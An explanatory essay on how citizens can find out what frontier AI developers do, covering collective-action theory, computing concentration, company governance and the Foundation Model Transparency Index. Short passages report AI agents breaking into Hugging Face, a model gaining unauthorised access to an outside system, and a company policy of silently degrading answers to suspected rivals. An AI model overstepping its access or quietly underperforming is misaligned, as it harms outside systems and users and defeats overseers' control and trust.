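# How citizens can find out what AI companies are doing and act on it together

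## Why citizens need shared information to act together

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their managers and engineers choose what a system learns from, which dangers to test for and when to sell it. Those choices affect many people who had no part in them, from programmers whose work changes to households near a new data centre. Most of these people know little about how the companies choose. Some of the evidence is secret, and much of the rest is public but long and technical, and few people have a reason to read it.

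Two problems reinforce each other. Citizens can't object in time to decisions they don't know about, and they have little reason to find out about them if they expect their objections to have no effect. Economists and sociologists worked out most of this logic decades ago when writing about tariffs, trade unions and riots. It applies whatever citizens want from AI. A patients' group that wants medical AI sooner faces the same problems as a parents' group that wants limits on chatbots for children.

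### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. California law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations in training. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. The work has four stages, which overlap in practice.

The developer first collects an enormous amount of text, computer code and images and trains the model on it, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of text with the actual fragment, then adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Further training turns this predictor into a usable assistant. People or other AI models score its answers, or it is given tasks with checkable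 results, such as writing programs that must run, and the developer reinforces whatever scores well. A few teams inside the company know what the data contained and which behaviour was rewarded. Outsiders can estimate the scale of training from chip orders and electricity use, but they can learn little else.

The developer's staff also test the model to find out what it can do, whether it could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it stays within its instructions. Sometimes an independent assessor also gets access. This is an outside body that examines the model or its safeguards and reports what it finds. The developer usually chooses the assessor and decides how long it has access and how much it can see.

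AI companies often use a model themselves before anyone else can. During this internal deployment, staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Outsiders cannot measure this part of AI research, and the public may not even know the model exists.

When a developer releases a model, customers get access to it and the developer normally publishes a transparency report (also called a model card or system card), which describes the model and gives selected test results. Millions of people can then see how the model behaves, but they can't see its training data, the tests left out of the report, or what other customers do with it. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, gives outside researchers far more to examine, though its training data usually stay private. According to an adviser to the European Commission, cited in the legal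 scholar Scott Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), trade-secret law often shields companies from public review when they supply governments with security and surveillance systems.

The public learns the most about an AI system when it is released. By then, the developer has already spent the money and made the choices that people may have wanted a say in.

### Why a large group can lose to a small one

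Suppose a rule on AI costs each of a million people 10 dollars and earns one company 10 million. To fight the rule, a person would have to read about it, write to a legislator and perhaps attend a hearing, at a cost of 20 dollars in time and fares. That is more than the 10 dollars they would save, so they have no financial reason to do it. The company can spend 2 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still gain 8 million. Yet if 10,000 objectors were enough to stop the rule, they would spend 200,000 dollars in total and save the public 10 million.

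This is a collective action problem, in which many people would gain from acting together but each has little reason to contribute. *collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates an argument that the economist Mancur Olson first published in 1965. On his account, making protest cheaper would not solve the problem. Even if taking part cost only 1 dollar, each person would still keep the 10 dollars if the others won and lose it if they failed, because one more letter hardly ever changes the result. A self-interested person would therefore save the dollar and hope the others win.

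People have less reason to work for a shared interest in a larger group, because each member gets a smaller share of whatever his own efforts win for the group. That share is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms in the same industry each get a good part of the benefit of any lobbying they do, and each can see at once whether the other is contributing, so they have reason to bargain. The frontier AI developers are much closer to that position than the public is, although rivals with different products are unlikely to agree on every rule.

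Olson thought a large group could get its members to act together only through selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Labour unions made membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers got from cooperatives, and associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance. Social pressure can also work in a big organisation made up of small groups, because members of a thirty-person local chapter notice who doesn't turn up, unlike subscribers to a mailing list of thirty thousand. Groups that are already well placed can use these incentives most easily. Doctors and lawyers usually organised before manual workers did, and the unemployed have organised hardly anywhere.

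### Why most voters stay uninformed

The million people in the example would first have to find out about their 10 dollars. The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that for most voters political research is a waste of effort. Its value is the voter's gain if the right party wins, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election. If the gain is 10,000 dollars and the chance is one in ten million, the research is worth a tenth of a cent. Ten minutes of the voter's time is worth more than that. Most people therefore rely on information they come across without looking for it, in conversation or on the radio. All voters might gain if the whole electorate were well informed, since parties would have to serve it better, but no one gains by becoming informed alone. This is usually called rational ignorance.

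Producers have more reason than consumers to follow policy that affects their trade. People typically earn their living from one or two sources but spend the money on hundreds of things, so they follow policy on their own trade closely and policy on any one purchase barely at all. Lobbying also takes more knowledge than voting, because lobbyists must draft proposals and answer objections. For these reasons, Downs expected democratic governments to lean towards producers even if voters were sensible and officials honest. He added that people can persuade others with a biased selection of true facts, without lying. An AI company could do this when it provides the only account of tests on a model it sells.

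Early hearings on AI in the US Congress fit this picture fairly well. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is weaker evidence of company influence than it first appears, because senators need witnesses who understand the technology. A person who has worked in an industry may also be its best-informed critic, and the last of the six hearings was on "Insiders' Perspectives".

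The calculation also changes if the voter cares about other people. If the right policy is worth 100 dollars to each of 300 million people, and the chance that one vote decides the election is still one in ten million, the expected benefit of an informed vote rises to 3,000 dollars. That is enough to justify spending several evenings on reading. Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy politics, want to sway other voters or plan to lobby, and a citizens' group consists largely of such people. Most voters can then spend no more time on politics than before, provided that a few members of the group do the reading and the others have good reason to trust them.

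### Where people cooperate anyway

People cooperate more than Olson's theory predicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had maintained for generations without state coercion or private ownership. In the arrangements that lasted, users helped make the rules, monitored one another, punished first offences lightly and had cheap ways to settle disputes. In laboratory games where a purely selfish player would put nothing into a common pot, people commonly start by putting in around half their money, and cut back when they see others giving less.

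The groups in Ostrom's best-known book ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, and their members could see the water, the fish and each other. Millions of strangers outside an AI company cannot see its training runs or what other citizens are doing. Ostrom's findings therefore do not solve Olson's problem for large, scattered publics, but they suggest it would ease if citizens could see what both the companies and their fellow citizens do.

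The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver disputed the claim that a group's size in itself makes it harder for members to act together. They pointed out that some goods take the same effort to provide however many people benefit. A disclosure duty, a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority, is such a good. Winning one takes as much work for a thousand people as for a million, and the million are more likely to include a few hundred with the time, money and persistence to do it. Failed movements leave fewer records than successful ones, so the historical evidence somewhat overstates the case for this view. Still, the argument suggests that a group's success depends less on its size than on whether its most willing members can find one another.

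### One missing person in a crowd

If most people will act once enough others do, what a group does depends heavily on who is willing to act early. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

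If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

Let F(x) be the share of the group with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter used riots to illustrate the model but also meant it for strikes, voting and the spread of rumours. It also applies to residents who might speak for or against a data centre at a planning meeting.

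*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an even starker case, in which everyone in a group is keen to act but needs one other person to start, so nobody does. Its main result, however, qualifies the original example. In simulations where people sometimes acted a little too early or held back by mistake, the outcome was less sensitive to small gaps, because a chance move could carry the process across them. This effect grew with the size of the group, so one missing person is unlikely to stop a movement of thousands. Even so, silence is poor evidence of what people want.

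People in these models can see what others do, but they don't know what others would be willing to do. Suppose three employees all agree with a letter, but each will sign only if the other two do. If none of them knows that the others are willing, nobody signs. Telling each of them privately doesn't solve the problem, because none of them knows whether the other two have also been told, and a colleague who hasn't been told won't sign. If all three are told together in the same room, that doubt disappears. Their willingness is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Similarly, if the thresholds in Granovetter's second crowd were common knowledge, all 100 people could see that acting together would meet everyone's threshold. They might still not act, but they would know that they could act together.

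Facts about AI companies therefore change what a person thinks is at stake, which raises or lowers their threshold for acting. When the facts are published openly, that person also learns that others have them. If a hundred legislators each read the same memo in private, they would learn the facts but not that the others knew them too.

People can be badly wrong about one another's views. In a survey of 6,119 Americans, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that between 66 and 80% backed major climate policies, while 80 to 90% of respondents underestimated that support. Psychologists call such a shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI, but polls do record people's stated opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, 21% support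 them and 30% are neutral, and that concern about AI crosses party lines. Residents who read those figures learn something about their neighbours' views, which may matter when the issue comes to a ballot, as it did in November 2026. But answering a pollster commits nobody to action, so polls are weak evidence of how many others must act before a person will join in. Common knowledge can also discourage action. A poll that finds little concern will deter the few who are concerned from acting, and a false rumour can spread through a crowd as readily as a true report.

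### Whether a public can judge technical matters

All this assumes that people can make sense of the facts once they have them. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1925), in *The phantom public*, doubted that they could. He followed public affairs for a living and admitted that he could not keep up with what democratic theory expected of him. He thought the important division was between insiders and outsiders. An outsider may be as clever as an insider but is not in a position to know the details or act on them. He observed that hardly anyone read the accounts railways published except executives, bankers, regulators and shippers. Lippmann wanted such publicity to continue without interruption, but he did not expect it to inform every voter. He thought the public could back or oppose the people in charge by asking whether they followed a settled rule or their own arbitrary wishes, and that it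 should stay out where no usable test of that kind existed.

The philosopher John Dewey replied two years later. He argued that a public forms when some people's dealings have serious and lasting effects on others. In industrial society, these effects had spread so widely that the people affected could not recognise themselves as a group. Dewey accepted that experts must carry out the inquiries, but he did not want them to set the policy. He compared citizens to people wearing shoes, who know where the shoe pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Citizens only needed to be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns, and he thought nobody could tell how well they would judge until open inquiry had replaced secrecy and propaganda.

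That last argument is hard to refute or confirm, since any failure of public judgement can be blamed on bad information. Lippmann's case is easier to check against how people spend their time, and a long transparency report probably has the same sort of readers as the railway accounts did. But the modest role he gives the public requires somebody to write down a rule that outsiders can hold insiders to. A frontier AI framework, a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, can contain such a rule. A citizen who cannot tell whether a test for help with biological weapons was well designed can still ask whether the company ran the promised test before release, and the answer is in the company's own records.

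## Working out who decides how AI is developed

A promise to run a test before release only matters if somebody can hold the company to it, so a citizens' group needs to know who could break the promise and who could stop them. It is easier to start with one decision, such as the release of a chatbot for teenagers, than with a whole company. The group lists everyone who could order the release, usually a few executives. It then lists everyone who may be able to refuse it, such as a board committee, a government or the company that rents out the computers. Finally, it lists everyone who could make it harder to delay, such as investors, big customers and a rival with a similar product. Beside each name, the group writes down the document that establishes the power, such as a share prospectus, a contract or a statute, or leaves a blank if it has found none.

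For frontier models the list of companies is short, because few organisations can afford to train one.

### What keeps the number of developers small

Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once regardless of how many customers it later gets. The research institute Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars in 2025 on computing for research and training, and 2.7 billion on serving customers. A company with 100 million paying customers could recover the 4.1 billion with 41 dollars from each, while a company with 10 million would need 410 dollars from each to fund an equally good model.

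Most of the research money goes to finding out what works. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. A newcomer that budgets only for the final run would leave out about nine-tenths of the cost. But a company that can see what worked for others can skip many of the failed experiments, which helps rivals stay close to the leader.

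Developers also need chips, and a few very large technology companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A newcomer would struggle to build its own data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that one drawing a gigawatt of power costs about 38 billion dollars up front, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Renting has also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year by May.

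Only investors with enormous sums can pay for this, and they have mostly backed the companies already in front. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised 132 billion dollars and Anthropic 95 billion. Together they took about a third of venture investment worldwide. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), citing the data firm CB Insights, puts the worldwide total at 698.3 billion dollars. That total doubled in a year, while the number of deals fell by 18%. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising businesses instead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make 770 billion dollars of capital investments this year.

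Specialist staff are scarce partly because people learn to manage a very large training run by working on one, and few employers have any. Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff and 47 to 67% to hardware, in an older breakdown. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered enormous pay to researchers he wanted to hire and hand-delivered soup to them. A large company can also hire a start-up's key people and license its technology without buying the firm, which is known as a reverse acquihire. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* mentions a lawsuit over Nvidia's deal of this kind with the chip company Groq, which may make the practice harder.

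Large companies also have an advantage in reaching users. OpenAI has around a billion users. Google can put a new model into its search engine and Microsoft can put one into its office software, while a start-up has to win each customer separately. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes how this advantage grows as computing power makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Records of how people use a product can also improve the next version, but outsiders cannot measure by how much, so a group should be careful about basing its case on user data.

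A company's models may also help it build their successors. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though this doesn't show how much the agents speed up research. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the first company to automate AI research could get far ahead of the others and entrench its lead, but allows that the effect might fade and let them catch up.

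A small example shows what has to be true for the argument to hold. Company A is three months ahead of company B, and each gains one point a month on some scale of ability. A then reaches a level at which its models double the speed of its research. Over the next three months A gains six points and B gains three, so the gap grows from three points to six. B then reaches the same level and also starts gaining two points a month, so it can cover six points in three months. The gap in ability has doubled, but B is still three months behind. For the lead to last, something else has to hold B back. A might buy up the available chips or keep its best model for internal use, or B might run out of money before it reaches the same level.

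### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, so if four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a thousand equal firms scores 10. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400. In their 2023 guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

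The index can be applied to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
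| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squares add up to about 2,220, roughly what four or five firms of equal size would score. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

The choice of market affects the result more than those errors do. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, since many chips run advertising systems and smaller companies' models, among other uses. If the world total was 16 million H100 equivalents, which is Epoch AI's reference figure, OpenAI's share falls to 11% and the five developers together contribute only about 325 points. Critics of the companies will prefer to count only the five developers, while defenders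 will prefer to count the whole world's capacity. Counting only the five is the better guide to who can train a frontier model this year. The world total is also relevant over a longer period, because the owners of the other chips could use them to train frontier models. The share of the two largest start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, is also rising. Epoch AI estimated that they together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. It calculated that a 20% share would double in two and a half years if they kept quadrupling their capacity annually while the world tripled its own.

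### Control that market shares leave out

An AI company's supplier may also be its shareholder and its competitor, but the index treats every firm as independent of the others. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 15 billion dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy 30 billion dollars' worth of Microsoft's computing capacity, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports. Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI, now SpaceXAI, in a deal worth up to 15 billion dollars a year. That income gives SpaceXAI a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant, so the two firms depend on each other and a map that shows them only as competitors is wrong.

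Investors can have control without a seat on the board. Microsoft had put more than 13 billion dollars into OpenAI by 2024 but had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that governed it. In late 2024 other investors put in 6.6 billion dollars on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary company. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* recounts both deals and the conversion a year later. So the group should look for such conditions in funding agreements, as well as finding out who the directors are.

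Governments appear on the map both as authorities and as customers who can ask for special versions and terms. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small set of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Market share figures would not show either intervention.

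It also helps to distinguish three kinds of power, because a company may have one without the others. Competition law deals mainly with market power, which is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers.

Power over the direction of research is the ability to decide which questions scientists can study and with what tools. According to the United Nations University, industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that large firms have pulled the field towards ever larger models through their presence at scientific conferences and their control of data and computing. Those who favour large models reply that researchers followed what worked. Both accounts can be true, and it is hard to know how much each explains when the people who might have tried something else lacked the chips.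 Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a clearer example. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company withdrew the policy after researchers objected, which they could do only because they had found out about it.

Political power is influence over what governments do. It can come from spending on elections or from a government's need for revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that about half of the $366 billion in venture capital that California attracted in 2026 had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that, according to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so needing revenue linked to a company does not necessarily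 stop a government from acting against it.

By Marciniak's test, a company is most concerning when people need its service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have nowhere to appeal. The test does not require deciding whether the company is too big, and a citizens' group can apply it to a school's tutoring software as well as to a frontier developer.

### Who inside a company can stop a model

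Researchers and testers are usually the first to notice a problem with a model, and they can report it and argue for delay. Executives normally decide whether to delay. A board can overrule them or dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the board can replace it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* identifies two bodies that review its models: an internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company paused training of its most advanced models and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." This shows that a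 company can delay a model even when competition is close. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can stop a chief executive who is determined to proceed, because Sam Altman was himself calling for a slowdown at the time.

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. The directors decide how much weight each gets and what to report about it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over that balance, not members of the public. The legal form therefore protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make a board do so. OpenAI's agreement with California goes further by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission when they deal with safety and security.

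The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the corporation's shares, but it appoints the corporation's directors, so it has much more control than its stake suggests. It can't provide an independent check if the same people serve on both boards, because they would be supervising themselves. A group can find out whether they do by comparing the two lists of directors.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control differently. Under the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace directors who refuse to, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. On other shareholder matters, a single special share carries 50.1% of the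 votes, and the seven founders decide by majority how to use it. Any four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined on these matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the vote in detail. Strategic partners' shares carry no general vote, though a partner that supplies computing capacity can influence the company in other ways. A board committee on safety and risk had two members in late October, the head of a drug company and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

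The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this arrangement, which spreads authority more widely, with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk. Zuckerberg likewise holds most of the votes at Meta. But nobody can outvote founders with this kind of control when they are wrong, and the trust has yet to overrule Anthropic's founders in public on anything important.

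In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its powers to dismiss Altman. It had the legal right to do so, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. But Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was back in five days and that two of the directors who had removed him resigned. So for each decision, the map also needs to include the people who would have to go along with it afterwards.

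### Whether rivals and open models weaken the companies' power

Many people in the industry think all this overstates the danger. They point first to open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. Studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best of them were about three months behind the leading closed models on average in October 2025, and about four months behind in May 2026. Estimates of the gap in cyberattack skills range from four to seven months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found gaps of four and five months for two Chinese models, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, matched the score of a closed model released 64 days earlier.

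This limits what a leading company can charge for any ability that is half a year old, but it gives citizens little say over what happens at the frontier. Hardly anyone who downloads the best open models can run them on their own hardware. One version of Kimi takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and a suggested set-up for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users would have to rent those chips, often from the same cloud companies. And, as with companies A and B, the gap in ability can widen when progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same.

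AI companies also compete closely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and within about five years investors regarded the two companies as roughly level on revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found that OpenAI had tripled its annual revenue rate in a year, to more than 40 billion dollars, and that Anthropic had more than tripled its own in a single quarter. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Customers can indeed leave a company whose product is worse, but they can't easily respond that way to a skipped test they never heard of. Close competition also makes it harder for developers to be cautious. A two-month delay matters little if nobody else is near, but a developer may lose its lead if a competitor is six weeks behind.

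Falling prices also support the optimists. In September 2026 the best open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one widely used index, at 30% of the price. Low prices are good evidence against market power over ordinary AI services, but they are weak evidence about whether new companies can enter at the frontier, where costs have risen. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. Low prices also don't help a household that objects to a data centre and buys no AI.

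The remaining argument is that power is concentrated, but that this makes AI easier to control. A regulator can inspect five companies but not five thousand. When users find a way round a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix them, whereas nobody can recall open weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. By contrast, the US government could hold back GPT-5.6 in June because one company controlled it.

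Konwinski grants that these risks are real but still thinks centralising is a mistake. He argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many people could look for errors and report them, and that leaving AI development to a few closed companies excludes most of the people who could do the same. He proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with its own computing power, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. A regulator with only a handful of firms to supervise also has few places outside them to hire experts or check claims, which is one reason large companies are accused of ending up writing their own rules.

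The case for letting a few companies control AI is strongest for abilities that could cause mass harm and can't be withdrawn once released. It is much weaker for everything else these companies decide, such as how a tutoring program treats children or which research questions get computing time. Even for dangerous abilities, having only five companies to inspect helps only if inspectors can see models before release, including those the companies use internally.

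## Establishing what the public is not told

Before asking a company to open its records, a citizens' group needs to know which facts are missing. A specific gap is harder to brush off than a general complaint that AI companies are secretive, which the companies can answer by pointing to the thousands of pages they publish. In 2025, for example, none of 13 well-known developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. A model trained on the test questions may score well without being any more capable.

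The group can start by listing what it wants to know as questions with short answers, such as "How much computing power did the final training run take?" It can then work out who has each answer.

### Sorting facts by who knows them

Each question goes into one of four groups, depending on whether the answer is public, known to an authority, known to outside assessors under contract, or known only to the company.

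The group first checks the developer's transparency report, frontier AI framework, terms of use and any investor filings. If the answer is there, it copies the exact words, with the date and model name, because an answer about last year's model may not hold for this year's.

If nothing turns up, citizens can look for a rule that requires the company to report to officials. California requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The Chinese developer Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities found by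 its model and now says future findings will appear in state databases. Citizens may not be able to read reports made to officials, but they know that a record exists outside the company and which office holds it.

Assessors can see much more than the public. OpenAI has agreements with four outside organisations that may examine saved versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the company still has a large say in what assessors examine and publish. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tools, OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of an episode that lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. So the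 group should record both that there was an assessor and which part the assessor saw.

The rest is known only to the company, or possibly to nobody. In August 2026, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR discovered that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If somebody had asked Anthropic in 2025 whether its filters had ever failed, an honest employee might have said no, so it is safer to ask what the company records and who has searched those records.

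Developers' public documents can also leave out who is responsible for a decision. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found a named role in these documents that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished but, as Help Net Security notes, none that can withdraw the approval. An outsider can't tell whether nobody has that job or the company hasn't said who does.

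### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A group can take some of its questions from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have used it since October 2023 to score developers on 100 questions about disclosure, called indicators, each worth one point. A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt for many products, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones.

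*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition. It has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, including data, human labour, computing power, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and stages of release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including the number of users, how often the company enforces its rules, and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

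The team asks each company for a report that answers all 100 questions about its flagship model. If an important company declines, the team compiles the report from public documents. Two team members score every answer separately and then discuss any differences. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores before discussion. Each company then gets a week to respond with corrections or new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points in 2025.

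Companies earn most of the points for disclosing their conduct, whether that conduct is good or bad. A company that fully described poor pay for the people who label its data would score higher on that subject than one that paid well but did not disclose it.

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
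| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new |
| xAI | 14 | new |

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on the models' wider impact. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

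IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and IBM put the total cost of the model it described at about 10 million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about 400 times as much on computing for research and training in 2025, so a rival would learn more from its disclosures. But concern about rivals doesn't explain why a company would withhold its policy on whistleblowers.

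### How far the scores fell

Disclosure probably got worse between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the drop of 17 points suggests. The changes in the table imply that the scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, to about 49. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall figure down, and several companies from the 2024 edition were not in the 2025 edition.

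Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted 36, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically optimised the model for.

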